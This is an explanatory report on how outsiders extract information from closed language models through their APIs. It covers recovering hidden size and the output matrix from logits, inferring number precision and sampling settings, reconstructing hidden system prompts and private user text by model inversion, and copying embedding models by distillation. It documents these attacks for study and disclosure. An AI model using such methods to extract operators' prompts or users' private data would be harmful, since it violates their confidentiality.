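| (1, 2) | −2.44 | −1.44 | −0.44 | −3.44 |
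| (3, 1) | −2.42 | −4.42 | −1.42 | −0.42 |
| (4, 3) | −3.19 | −4.19 | −0.19 | −2.19 |

The third row is no longer the sum of the first two. For token 1, the sum is −4.86 but the actual value is −3.19. The difference is the same for every token, 1.67, so the change adds only one new direction, in which all the scores rise or fall together. Yang and colleagues proved that, in general, adding a different constant to each row of a table of scores changes its rank by at most one.

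An observer can remove even that one dimension by subtracting each output's average logprob from every logprob in that output, as Finlayson and colleagues did. The unknown constant is part of both the logprob and the average, so it cancels. The logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and the logprobs in the first row above both become (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5). After the observer does the same to the other two rows, the third row is again exactly the sum of the first two.

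### Counting dimensions despite rounding

All this assumes exact arithmetic. Real servers store numbers with limited precision, sometimes only 16 or 8 bits, and the rounding errors point in every direction, so a new output is never exactly a combination of earlier ones. A naive count would therefore treat every output as independent.

Singular values avoid this problem. They measure how far the outputs extend along each of several perpendicular directions, from the strongest to the weakest, and in exact arithmetic the number of nonzero singular values equals the rank. For the three lists of logits above, they are 12.5, 2.9 and 0. If a rounding error turns the last 5 in the table into 5.01, the rank technically becomes three, but the third singular value is only 0.002. The second is about a quarter of the first, while the third is less than a thousandth of the second. The hidden size is the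 number of singular values before that sharp drop.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 outputs added one substantial singular value, and further outputs added only tiny ones.

Strictly, the count is a lower bound. It equals the hidden size only if the hidden states vary in all d directions and the output matrix doesn't flatten any of them. Carlini and colleagues considered a failure very unlikely and checked six open models:

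| Model | Hidden size | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Five of the six results are off by one at most. GPT-2 Small is off by 11, so the researchers examined its hidden states over 10,000 queries. At the model's default precision, the hidden states varied in only 757 directions. At a much higher precision the missing directions appeared, but the weakest dozen or so were far weaker than the rest. The measurement therefore correctly counted the dimensions GPT-2 Small effectively uses, which are fewer than its designers gave it. An outsider studying a closed model couldn't tell whether the result was the designed width or only the number of dimensions effectively used, although in this set the problem affected only the smallest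 model.

Normalization, which rescales the hidden state just before the output matrix, is another possible complication. A common version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries, which removes one direction. Most models that use it then add a fixed vector, which restores that direction. The two operations leave a slight trace in the singular values, and Carlini and colleagues found it in the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3 models ada and babbage. This makes sense, since GPT-3 has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

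### Five OpenAI models

Commercial APIs returned logprobs for only a few of the most likely tokens, but customers could obtain the full list of scores by combining those logprobs with logit bias. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied their method to five models the company offered on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the matrix | Matrix error |
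|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right. Few claims about closed models are this well supported. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. It had already retired the other three models, so publishing their sizes did no harm. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

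In 2021, the research group EleutherAI published Leo Gao's comparison of benchmark scores, which gave evidence of the sizes of ada and babbage. Babbage scored within 1.2 percentage points of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on all four tests for which he had percentages, and ada's scores were similar to those of the 350-million-parameter model. Gao called this evidence suggestive but not ironclad. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists the widths of those two GPT-3 models as 2,048 and 1,024, which match the widths Carlini and colleagues measured for babbage and ada in 2024. The benchmark comparison and the algebraic method are independent, so their agreement makes both results more credible.

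The team recovered the output matrix only for ada and babbage. They did not recover the other three matrices, to protect the weights, so the table gives estimated costs for those. The error in the last column is the root-mean-square difference between the recovered weights and the real ones, so an outsider could not have calculated it without OpenAI's help. On the six open models the error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, and for a randomly initialized matrix it was about 0.02. If OpenAI's weights are on a similar scale, the recovered matrices were about 30 to 40 times closer to the real ones than a random matrix would be.

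### The estimate of 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo

The hidden size that people usually associate with GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from the other team, Finlayson and colleagues. They first tried their method on Pythia models with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at each model's hidden size. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from the 0125 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650.

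That range is the measurement. To get from there to 4,096, the researchers made two further assumptions.

The researchers first assumed that the measured hidden size was too high. A faulty output, caused by their own code or OpenAI's servers, would fall outside the model's subspace and could add a dimension to the count. With 504 faulty outputs, a hidden size of 4,096 would look like 4,600. They had some reason to suspect faults, because OpenAI's API didn't always return the same probabilities for the same request. An overestimate is plausible, since faults of this kind can only raise the count. But 504 is about one output in twelve, which is a high rate, and the researchers offer the figure as an illustration, not as a count of faults they had found.

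Their second assumption was that the hidden size is a power of two, as is traditional, and the nearest power of two below the measured range is 4,096. This assumption is weaker than the first, because only three of the eight GPT-3 models in OpenAI's 2020 paper have a power-of-two width, and the largest is 12,288 wide. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and gpt-oss-120b has a width of 2,880. The measured range also contains at least one fairly round number, 4,608, which is 9 × 512.

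The evidence supports a hidden size of at most about 4,650, and 4,096 is an educated guess. Finlayson and colleagues call it a "guess" when they explain the number, although their abstract simply gives an estimate of about 4,096. The public can't check this guess against the exact sizes Carlini and colleagues found, because OpenAI had them withheld and because they belong to different versions of the model.

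### What is missing from the recovered matrix

"Up to a change of coordinates" is a serious qualification. The outputs of a model depend only on the product W · h, and many pairs of W and h have the same product. In the four-token example, replace the rows of W with (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and replace the hidden state (1, 2) with (−1, 2). The logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0. In general, for any invertible d × d matrix G:

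W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h)

An outsider can recover W · G for some G but can't find out which G it is. The rest of the network doesn't help, because earlier layers rewritten to produce G⁻¹ · h instead of h would give the same output when combined with W · G. Carlini and colleagues proved that exact recovery is impossible for all the common transformer designs. For babbage, G has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million unknowns. In theory, normalization restricts G to rotations and reflections, which roughly halves the number of unknowns, but the team had no efficient way to use this restriction.

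Some relationships between tokens stay the same for any choice of G. In the original example the third row is the sum of the first two, and in the altered version (1, 2) is still the sum of (1, 1) and (0, 1). But the lengths of the rows and the angles between them can change. The rows for tokens 1 and 2 are at right angles in the original and 45 degrees apart in the altered version. This matters because researchers who study open models often use such angles to judge which tokens a model treats as similar.

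The method also doesn't recover any layer before the last. It works because the step from the hidden state to the logits is linear, so a combination of hidden states gives the same combination of logits. The earlier steps include attention, normalization and activation functions, which are nonlinear, so combining their inputs doesn't generally give the same combination of outputs. Carlini and colleagues say they see no obvious way to extend the method past this nonlinearity.

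Earlier work on stealing parameters had the opposite strengths. Carlini and colleagues trace it to 2019, when Milli and others showed how to copy a two-layer network almost exactly from its gradients (how fast its output changes as its input changes). In 2020 Jagielski and others did this using only outputs, by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changed. Later papers extended this to deeper networks. All of these networks used an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the positions of the creases depend directly on the weights.

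These methods recover every layer, working upward from the input, but only in very small networks. Carlini and colleagues describe the typical target as three layers with 100 neurons. The methods don't work on language models for several reasons. The input is a sequence of tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The activation functions are usually smooth, so there are no creases to find. The methods also can't handle attention, and language models are many orders of magnitude larger. Carlini and colleagues avoided nearly all of these problems by starting from the output, but they recovered only one layer. The closest earlier work, by Zanella-Béguelin and others in 2021, recovered the private last layer of a model whose other layers were already public.

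### From a width to a parameter count

People mostly want to know a model's hidden size because they want to know how big the model is. In a standard transformer the two are related by a simple formula. Each layer has an attention part with four d × d matrices and a feed-forward part with two matrices of d × 4d, which makes 12d² weights per layer. With L layers:

parameters ≈ 12 × L × d²

For GPT-3 models with 24 layers, this formula gives about 300 million parameters at a width of 1,024 and 1.2 billion at 2,048. The real figures are 350 million and 1.3 billion, and the vectors for individual tokens account for most of the difference. But the formula needs the number of layers, which the output matrix doesn't reveal. It also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token.

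Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Each layer has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, selects two experts out of eight. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) explains that this lets developers add parameters while keeping computation per token roughly constant. We therefore have to distinguish total parameters from active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. The figures below come from the GPT-3 paper, *Mixtral of Experts*, *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) and OpenAI's gpt-oss model card.

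| Model | Hidden size | Layers | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.7 billion | all |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 32 | 47 billion | about 13 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 24 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 36 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |

The first two models have the same width and number of layers, but one has seven times as many parameters as the other. The two gpt-oss models have output matrices of the same shape, so Carlini and colleagues' method would return the same hidden size for both, although the larger has more than five times as many parameters. That larger model is also narrower than GPT-3 6.7B, despite having about 17 times as many parameters.

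Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo likely had a similar number of active parameters. They warned that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model. Their estimate is a conjecture that depends on another conjecture, that the hidden size is 4,096. If it isn't, the comparison with 7-billion-parameter models loses much of its basis. Mixtral has a hidden size of 4,096 but nearly twice as many active parameters as they estimated for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

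Two papers from 2026 estimate model sizes from ordinary text answers, without logprobs. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models predict the next word in 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, on the assumption that larger models memorize more. On 19 dense open models, each held out in turn, the estimates were always within a factor of two of the true size. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method gives a point estimate of 17 billion parameters and a lower bound of 9 billion. This counts against the simplest reading of the 7 billion figure, that the model is dense and has 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model could have 7 billion active parameters and many more in total.

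For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on the count. In tests on 16 such open models, every bound was valid, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total, so multiplying them by a fixed factor wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used obscure facts instead of famous texts. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year, and storage takes parameters. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%, which suggests that the facts are spread over all the experts. The test therefore helps estimate total parameter count, which is hardest to infer from hidden size, but its margin of error is about a factor of three in either direction.

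The two methods can give very different answers. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's point estimate is 122 billion parameters, with a lower bound of 111 billion, while Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion, with a range from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. Nikolić's lower bound is compatible with Li's estimate, but the two central estimates differ by a factor of 18. Outsiders have been able to measure a model's width far more precisely than its parameter count. Carlini and colleagues recovered ada's exact hidden size for a dollar.

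### Low rank over longer stretches of text

The softmax bottleneck applies to one token at a time and implies nothing about how a model's scores for the tenth word of a reply relate to those for the first, because the model runs its whole nonlinear network again at every step. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether longer stretches of text have a similar structure in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*.

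The researchers built large tables of scores from open models. Each row was a prompt, and each column paired a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. The tables were approximately low-rank, meaning that a weighted sum of a fairly small number of rows nearly reproduces any other row. The researchers could use these sums to continue a prompt by combining the model's scores for unrelated prompts, even nonsensical ones. The resulting text was mostly coherent, though it differed measurably from the model's own output.

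This structure doesn't follow from the shape of the output matrix. The singular values of the tables shrink gradually, with no cliff, following a power law in which the i-th value is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. If α is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions is enough for a given accuracy however large the table grows, whereas below 0.5 the number needed grows with the table. For the open model OLMo-7B, α was about 0.54. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1B had an α of 0.37, so models seem to acquire the structure by learning from text. Without a cliff, outsiders can't read off the hidden size, and they learn nothing new about a closed model's architecture from this result.

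It has more to do with copying a model's behaviour. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same three researchers prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy of any model with this structure, if it can request the model's logits on text it chooses. "Efficient" means that the time and the number of queries grow only polynomially, though both could still be large in practice. The researchers ran a simplified version on a tiny model trained on children's stories. The copy wrote readable fragments, including one about an upset baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

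The proof requires the approximation error to fall quickly as dimensions are added, to about 1/d^C with d dimensions, for some large constant C. When the researchers measured a real model with a billion parameters, the error fell as roughly 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many dimensions. The researchers say their assumption matches real models "up to the exponent", but whether the guarantee is useful depends on the exponent. The theorem also assumes an API that returns scores for the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model with such an API, even before the companies tightened their interfaces.

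## Precision, sampling settings and hidden prompts in token probabilities

Measuring a model's width took thousands of outputs, but other facts show up in much smaller samples. The probabilities in a reply depend on the model's weights, the number format the servers calculate in, and any instructions placed before the customer's text. The returned text also depends on the settings for choosing a token. Researchers have inferred number formats, settings and instructions from outputs. The company that runs the servers usually chooses the format, but the instructions often belong to an operator, a separate company that has built an application on the model.

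### The grid behind the logits

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and so leave gaps between the numbers they can represent. The gaps double in size at every power of two (1, 2, 4 and so on). Formats with fewer digits have wider gaps but save memory and time.

| Format | Bits per number | Gap between neighbours, from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
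| FP32 | 32 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 0.25 |

BF16 has wider gaps than FP16 but covers the same enormous range as FP32, which makes it popular for neural networks.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, showed that 20 logprobs from a single API call are enough to tell which of these grids the logits came from. The logprobs themselves look like arbitrary FP32 numbers whatever the model used. Softmax has subtracted the same constant from every logit (about 3.41 in the toy model with the cat), and the server typically computes that constant in FP32, so the subtraction moves every value off the grid. Adding the constant back restores it. In the published example, the constant is 3.1374:

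| Token | Logprob | Logprob plus constant |
|---|---|---|
| line break | −1.0124 | 2.125 |
| " I" | −2.3718 | 0.765625 |
| space | −2.8288 | 0.30859375 |
| " You" | −3.7936 | −0.65625 |
| " It" | −4.0593 | −0.921875 |

BF16 can represent every number in the last column. Between 2 and 4, for example, BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart, and 2.125 is exactly 136/64. With a constant of 3.14, the first value would be 2.1276, which falls between two BF16 numbers.

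An outsider doesn't know the constant, but a wrong guess is very unlikely to put all 20 values on a coarse grid. The researchers estimate that a BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being on the coarser FP8 grid, so the chance that all 20 would be is about 1 in 10³⁰.

### What the precision test found

The team ran 100 prompts on each of ten commercial models.

| Format of the logits | Models | Prompts that agreed |
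|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

The companies have not confirmed these results, whereas OpenAI confirmed the hidden sizes for Carlini and colleagues. The evidence for the method comes from GPT-Neo, an open model whose logits the researchers rounded to known formats. The notable error was that the test misidentified E4M3 as E5M2, the other FP8 format, in 11% of cases. In one case, the true logits included 1.625, 0.625, −0.75 and −1. Adding 1.375 to each gives 3, 2, 0.625 and 0.375, all of which are also on the coarser E5M2 grid, and the logprobs could not show which set was right. Testing more prompts usually resolves the ambiguity. Similar coincidences, at large logit values where the grid is coarse, explain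 the few stray results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano.

The table gives stronger evidence for BF16 logits in GPT-4o than for FP32 logits in GPT-4. The test returns BF16 when the values fit a coarse grid, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. It returns FP32 when nothing coarser fits, which would also happen if a server rescaled BF16 logits in FP32 before softmax or if the model used a non-standard number format. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's newer models may have a different base architecture or training method, but a change in the serving software could have produced the same pattern.

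The test also applies only to the logits, the last numbers before softmax. One remedy in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) recomputes only the output layer in FP32. A model served that way could run nearly all its computation in BF16 and still produce FP32 logits. A company could also store most of the weights in eight bits and calculate the logits in BF16. The test can therefore only partly show customers whether they are getting a cheaper, more heavily rounded version of a model.

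They have a reason to ask, because rounding can change the text. Suppose the two highest-scoring tokens have logits of 20.03 and 20.06. In FP16, the second still has the higher logit. In BF16, representable values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so both logits round to 20 and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which token is chosen. One different token can then change the rest of the reply.

Precision is mainly a property of the serving system. Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought an attacker would gain little from learning it, and noted that adding a small amount of random noise to the logprobs would hide it. Full-precision logits can reveal more about the servers. According to *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), the same model produces logits with different bit patterns on different hardware, and a classifier trained on examples from each set-up can learn to tell the set-ups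 apart.

In exact arithmetic, the constant that softmax removes cannot be recovered from probabilities or token choices. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding can reveal it when a server adds a logit bias, even if the server returns only the chosen token. They showed this on open models and open-source serving software that they ran themselves, and it is unknown how common the leak is in commercial services. They also found that subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias removes the differences they had exploited. Across 9,216 random biases, this change never altered the chosen token.

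### Sampling settings

After softmax, the server chooses a token, but most services don't draw from the full list of probabilities. Three settings commonly affect the choice. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy model's probability for "mat" rises from 0.665 to 0.867. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the toy model would keep "mat" and "sofa", which together reach 0.91, and would never choose "moon".

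These settings are detectable in ordinary text because some answers never appear. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, reported that ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers when repeatedly asked to roll a twenty-sided die. Their results list 115 answers, and a fair die would show all 20 faces in that many rolls about 95% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

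Top-k can be told apart from top-p because it leaves the same number of candidate tokens for every prompt, while top-p leaves fewer when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. On four open models with k set between 1 and 500, the team's estimates of k were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average, though they were less accurate above about 300.

For ChatGPT, four prompts gave estimates of p from 0.74 to 0.86, with an average of 0.81. This average is much less reliable than the estimates for the open models. Estimating p requires the probability of each answer before the cut, and for ChatGPT, Ippolito and colleagues used probabilities from versions of GPT-3 instead. If ChatGPT had favourite numbers, the missing faces of the die would reflect its training more than its settings. The researchers also collected some answers from the December 2022 release and others from the January 2023 release,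 and OpenAI could have used different settings for different users. The researchers said they had no way to validate the figure.

Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*. They assumed that the outsider has more information, namely the underlying model's probabilities for the top two tokens, which is realistic when an application runs on a public API. They identified the type of sampling almost perfectly and estimated temperature, k and p closely, at a cost of $0.80 to $40 for four versions of GPT-3. However, they recovered settings they had applied themselves and did not test a real company's product.

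The value of keeping these settings secret is also debatable. Naseh and colleagues calculate that a company would spend $63,000 to compare nine configurations if it paid 20 people to read each of 100 paragraphs per configuration. In their scenario, the company harmed is a start-up that has tuned the settings for a product built on someone else's model. Developers who use the API directly often choose the settings themselves, in which case there is no secret to protect. Ippolito and colleagues saw a public benefit in outsiders knowing the settings, because it makes machine-written text easier to detect.

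### Recovering a hidden prompt

Operators usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the server places before each user's message. Users don't see these instructions. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether the probabilities for the next token contain enough information to reconstruct the text before it.

A small experiment suggested that token probabilities might retain traces of earlier text. Researchers replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the model's probabilities with and without the change at later points in the passage. The effect on likely tokens soon faded almost to nothing. But when the researchers compared the full lists of probabilities bit by bit, many bits still differed dozens of tokens later, because the change still affected the probabilities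 of tokens the model would almost never write.

No formula turns these traces back into text, so the team trained a second, much smaller language model to do it. They used a collection of 2.33 million prompts, each paired with the probabilities that Meta's Llama 2 7B produced after it. The smaller model recovered 27% of new prompts from the same collection word for word, and 23% when the probabilities came from the chat version of Llama 2. A comparison model given only sampled text recovered none exactly.

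Many of the failed reconstructions were close to the original prompt. A question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The reconstruction kept the form of the question but got the names wrong, and names may be the sensitive part of a hidden prompt.

Each token's probability carries only a little information about the prompt, so the second model reconstructed prompts poorly until it had probabilities for nearly the whole vocabulary. The most likely tokens were more useful than an equal number of unlikely ones. A few top logprobs from one step are enough to identify a number format, but not to recover a prompt with this method.

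### Why several steps reveal more than one

Morris and colleagues used the probabilities for only the first token of the reply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used probabilities from up to 64 steps. This was practical because the outputs occupy a low-dimensional space, so a few thousand numbers can represent a full list of probabilities without losing information. The table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat that each method recovered exactly. Morris and two co-authors published the text-only method in 2024.

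| Test prompts | Morris and colleagues, best version | Text only | Nazir and colleagues, 1 step | Nazir and colleagues, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, as in training | 23.4 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 51.1 |
| Requests for code | 8.2 | 16.9 | 3.2 | 60.5 |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 6.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13.0 |

With one step, the new method was no better overall than the old one, so the gain comes almost entirely from the extra steps. The model uses a hidden state to predict the next token, and the start of a reply may depend little on most of the prompt. If a user asks for an email to a friend about holiday plans, the reply may begin with "Sure" whatever the destination. Details such as the destination strongly affect the probabilities only when the reply gets to them.

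In one example from Nazir and colleagues, the hidden words "felt" and "afraid" became recoverable only after several steps. "Afraid" emerged when the model wrote "fear", as expected, since models often paraphrase what they were asked. But "felt" emerged when the model wrote "have", so paraphrasing can't be the whole explanation.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of more steps from the effect of more scores per step. They searched for inputs of up to three random tokens to a very small model with 33 million parameters. The table shows how often they found the exact input.

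| Scores known per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the text | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Over a long reply, five scores per step are nearly as good as the complete list. But the search needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model, even if the API returns a few top logprobs. The search also gets much harder as the input grows. With the complete list for one step and a far longer search, the success rate on this model fell from 100% for three tokens to 14% for ten.

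### How far the results carry over

These probability-based tests all targeted open models. Nazir and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Recovery was hardest on Llama 3.1, where they recovered 33% of general instructions and 22% of the code requests with 32 steps. They suspect this is because Llama 3 had more thorough safety and instruction training.

Their method also has to learn each target separately. The version trained on Llama 2 7B Chat scored 84 on that model in token F1, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap between the guessed and real words. On Mistral 7B Instruct it scored 38, while the text-only method scored 61. An outsider using the method on a closed model would therefore probably need a large set of that model's own outputs. Nazir and colleagues needed more than 500 gigabytes to store theirs, even compressed.

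System prompts, the usual motive for this research, were much harder to reconstruct than ordinary requests. On two collections of them, the method scored 38 and 34 on token F1, compared with 89 for general instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. Nazir and colleagues think system prompts are harder because developers train chat models not to reveal them. At these scores, a reconstruction shares a fair number of words with the original, which may reveal what an application is for but is not enough to establish whether the operator included a particular instruction.

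Withholding logprobs makes inversion harder but doesn't prevent it. Morris and colleagues thought that returning only text, and always choosing the most likely token, was a foolproof defence. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, from a reply to the prompt before it. Given a single reply and no probabilities, it exactly recovered 65 of 100 short prompts to the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model. The exact recovery rate fell to 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat. It was also much lower for GPT-4o, although the reconstructed prompts were often close in meaning.

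### Whose prompt is it?

A recovered prompt is text that someone wrote, and it reveals nothing about the model's design or the servers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes two cases. A user's prompt is at risk from someone else who handles the output, such as the operator of one of several computers running a model together, who sees only one reply. A system prompt is at risk from users, who can ask as many questions as they like.

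Skapars and colleagues tested the privacy risk to users by running their search on 5,000 synthetic chat messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal details. They recovered no message in full, but they found 139 private tokens, including parts of passwords and identity card numbers. That is less than 1% of the private tokens, so the danger would come mainly from someone with a large collection of outputs. The researchers advise companies to cover stored logits in their user data agreements, because a log that contains only scores may still reveal some of what people wrote.

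The system prompt may be a large part of an operator's product, but it also determines how the application treats its users, who have no say in it. Morris and colleagues present their work partly as a step towards wider access to prompts, arguing that secrecy undermines users' trust and makes language models harder to evaluate and regulate. The company that owns the model can't settle this conflict just by deciding how much to disclose about its own technology, because the prompts belong to its customers.

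## What embedding endpoints reveal

One request to OpenAI's larger embedding model returns a vector of 3,072 numbers, far more than the few logprobs that come with a chat reply. The vector comes from a separate model and its length is usually a product decision, so it doesn't reveal the hidden size of the company's chat model. Researchers have learned a good deal from these vectors, mostly about the embedding models and the texts that customers embed.

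### Vector length and hidden size

The confusion has a historical basis. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI embedding models that started from GPT models. The text embedding was the last hidden state at a marker that closes the text, so its length equaled the model's width, which was 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 12,288. OpenAI had already published these widths in its GPT-3 paper, so the vector lengths revealed nothing new.

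The length of a Gemini embedding doesn't reveal the width of the underlying model. According to *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Google started from Gemini's weights and trained the model further on pairs of related texts. The embedding model averages its hidden states over the whole input, and a new weight matrix converts the average into 3,072 entries, a number Google chose. The paper uses a symbol for the underlying model's width and doesn't give its value.

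Customers can often choose the vector's length too. Several companies train their embedding models to put the most useful information in the first entries, so that customers can cut off the rest. OpenAI's larger model still beats its predecessor on a standard benchmark when its vectors are cut from 3,072 entries to 256. Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4* describes a model that offers four lengths, from 256 to 1,536 entries. Choosing a shorter vector doesn't change the width of the model that produces it.

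OpenAI now discloses much less about its embedding models than it did in 2022. *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), its launch post for text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, covers scores, prices and how to shorten embeddings, but not architecture, size or parent model. OpenAI's guide adds that the models use the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and have a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. Both facts are consistent with a parent from the GPT-3.5 period but don't establish one, since companies often reuse tokenizers. Response times also provide evidence about the architecture of one of these models, which belongs with the discussion of shared servers. The guide still states that embedding size "varies with the complexity of the underlying model". This was true of the 2022 family, and the line is probably left over from then.

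Google remains more open about the relationship, though not about the details. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) describes the newer model as "built on the Gemini architecture", which is a weaker statement than the earlier one because two models can share an architecture without sharing weights.

### Copying an embedding model

Distillation suits embedding models well because every response contains a complete vector that the copy can be trained to reproduce. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) distilled OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They had only the endpoints and public documentation, whereas earlier work on copying text embedding models had assumed knowledge of the original's architecture and training data.

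They collected vectors for about 8.7 million search queries and web passages and trained BERT, an open model from 2018, to produce vectors pointing in the same directions. The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere. Training the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, took 268 hours on one rented graphics card and cost about $198. The total for each copy was less than $300.

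The table compares search quality when the larger BERT copy embeds both the queries and the passages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model ranks its first ten results.

| Test | Cohere original | Cohere copy | OpenAI original | OpenAI copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, similar to the training text | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| 17 collections, mostly on other subjects | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

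The copies are about as good as the originals on familiar material, but score nearly six points lower on average elsewhere. The gap varies by task. The OpenAI copy finds duplicate questions almost as well as the original (88.0 against 88.9), but scores only 40.0 on financial questions, where the original scores 54.7.

It isn't clear that a rival would gain much from such a copy, because it was already possible to build a competitive model without copying one. Tamber and colleagues cite other researchers who had trained a model from the smaller version of BERT and scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's.

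A copy may be more useful to existing customers. When the Cohere copy embedded the queries and Cohere's own model embedded the passages, the search scored 51.9 on the 17 collections, less than a point below the original. A customer with a large collection already embedded by Cohere's model could search it without sending new queries to Cohere. The same arrangement worked less well for OpenAI, scoring 47.4.

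As with distillation in general, a good copy reveals little about how the original works. The study's best clue about architecture came from public information about Cohere. The company had published a tokenizer of the type BERT uses, its model accepted at most 512 tokens, and its vectors had 1,024 entries, like those of the larger BERT, so Tamber and colleagues suspected that Cohere had started from a variant of that model.

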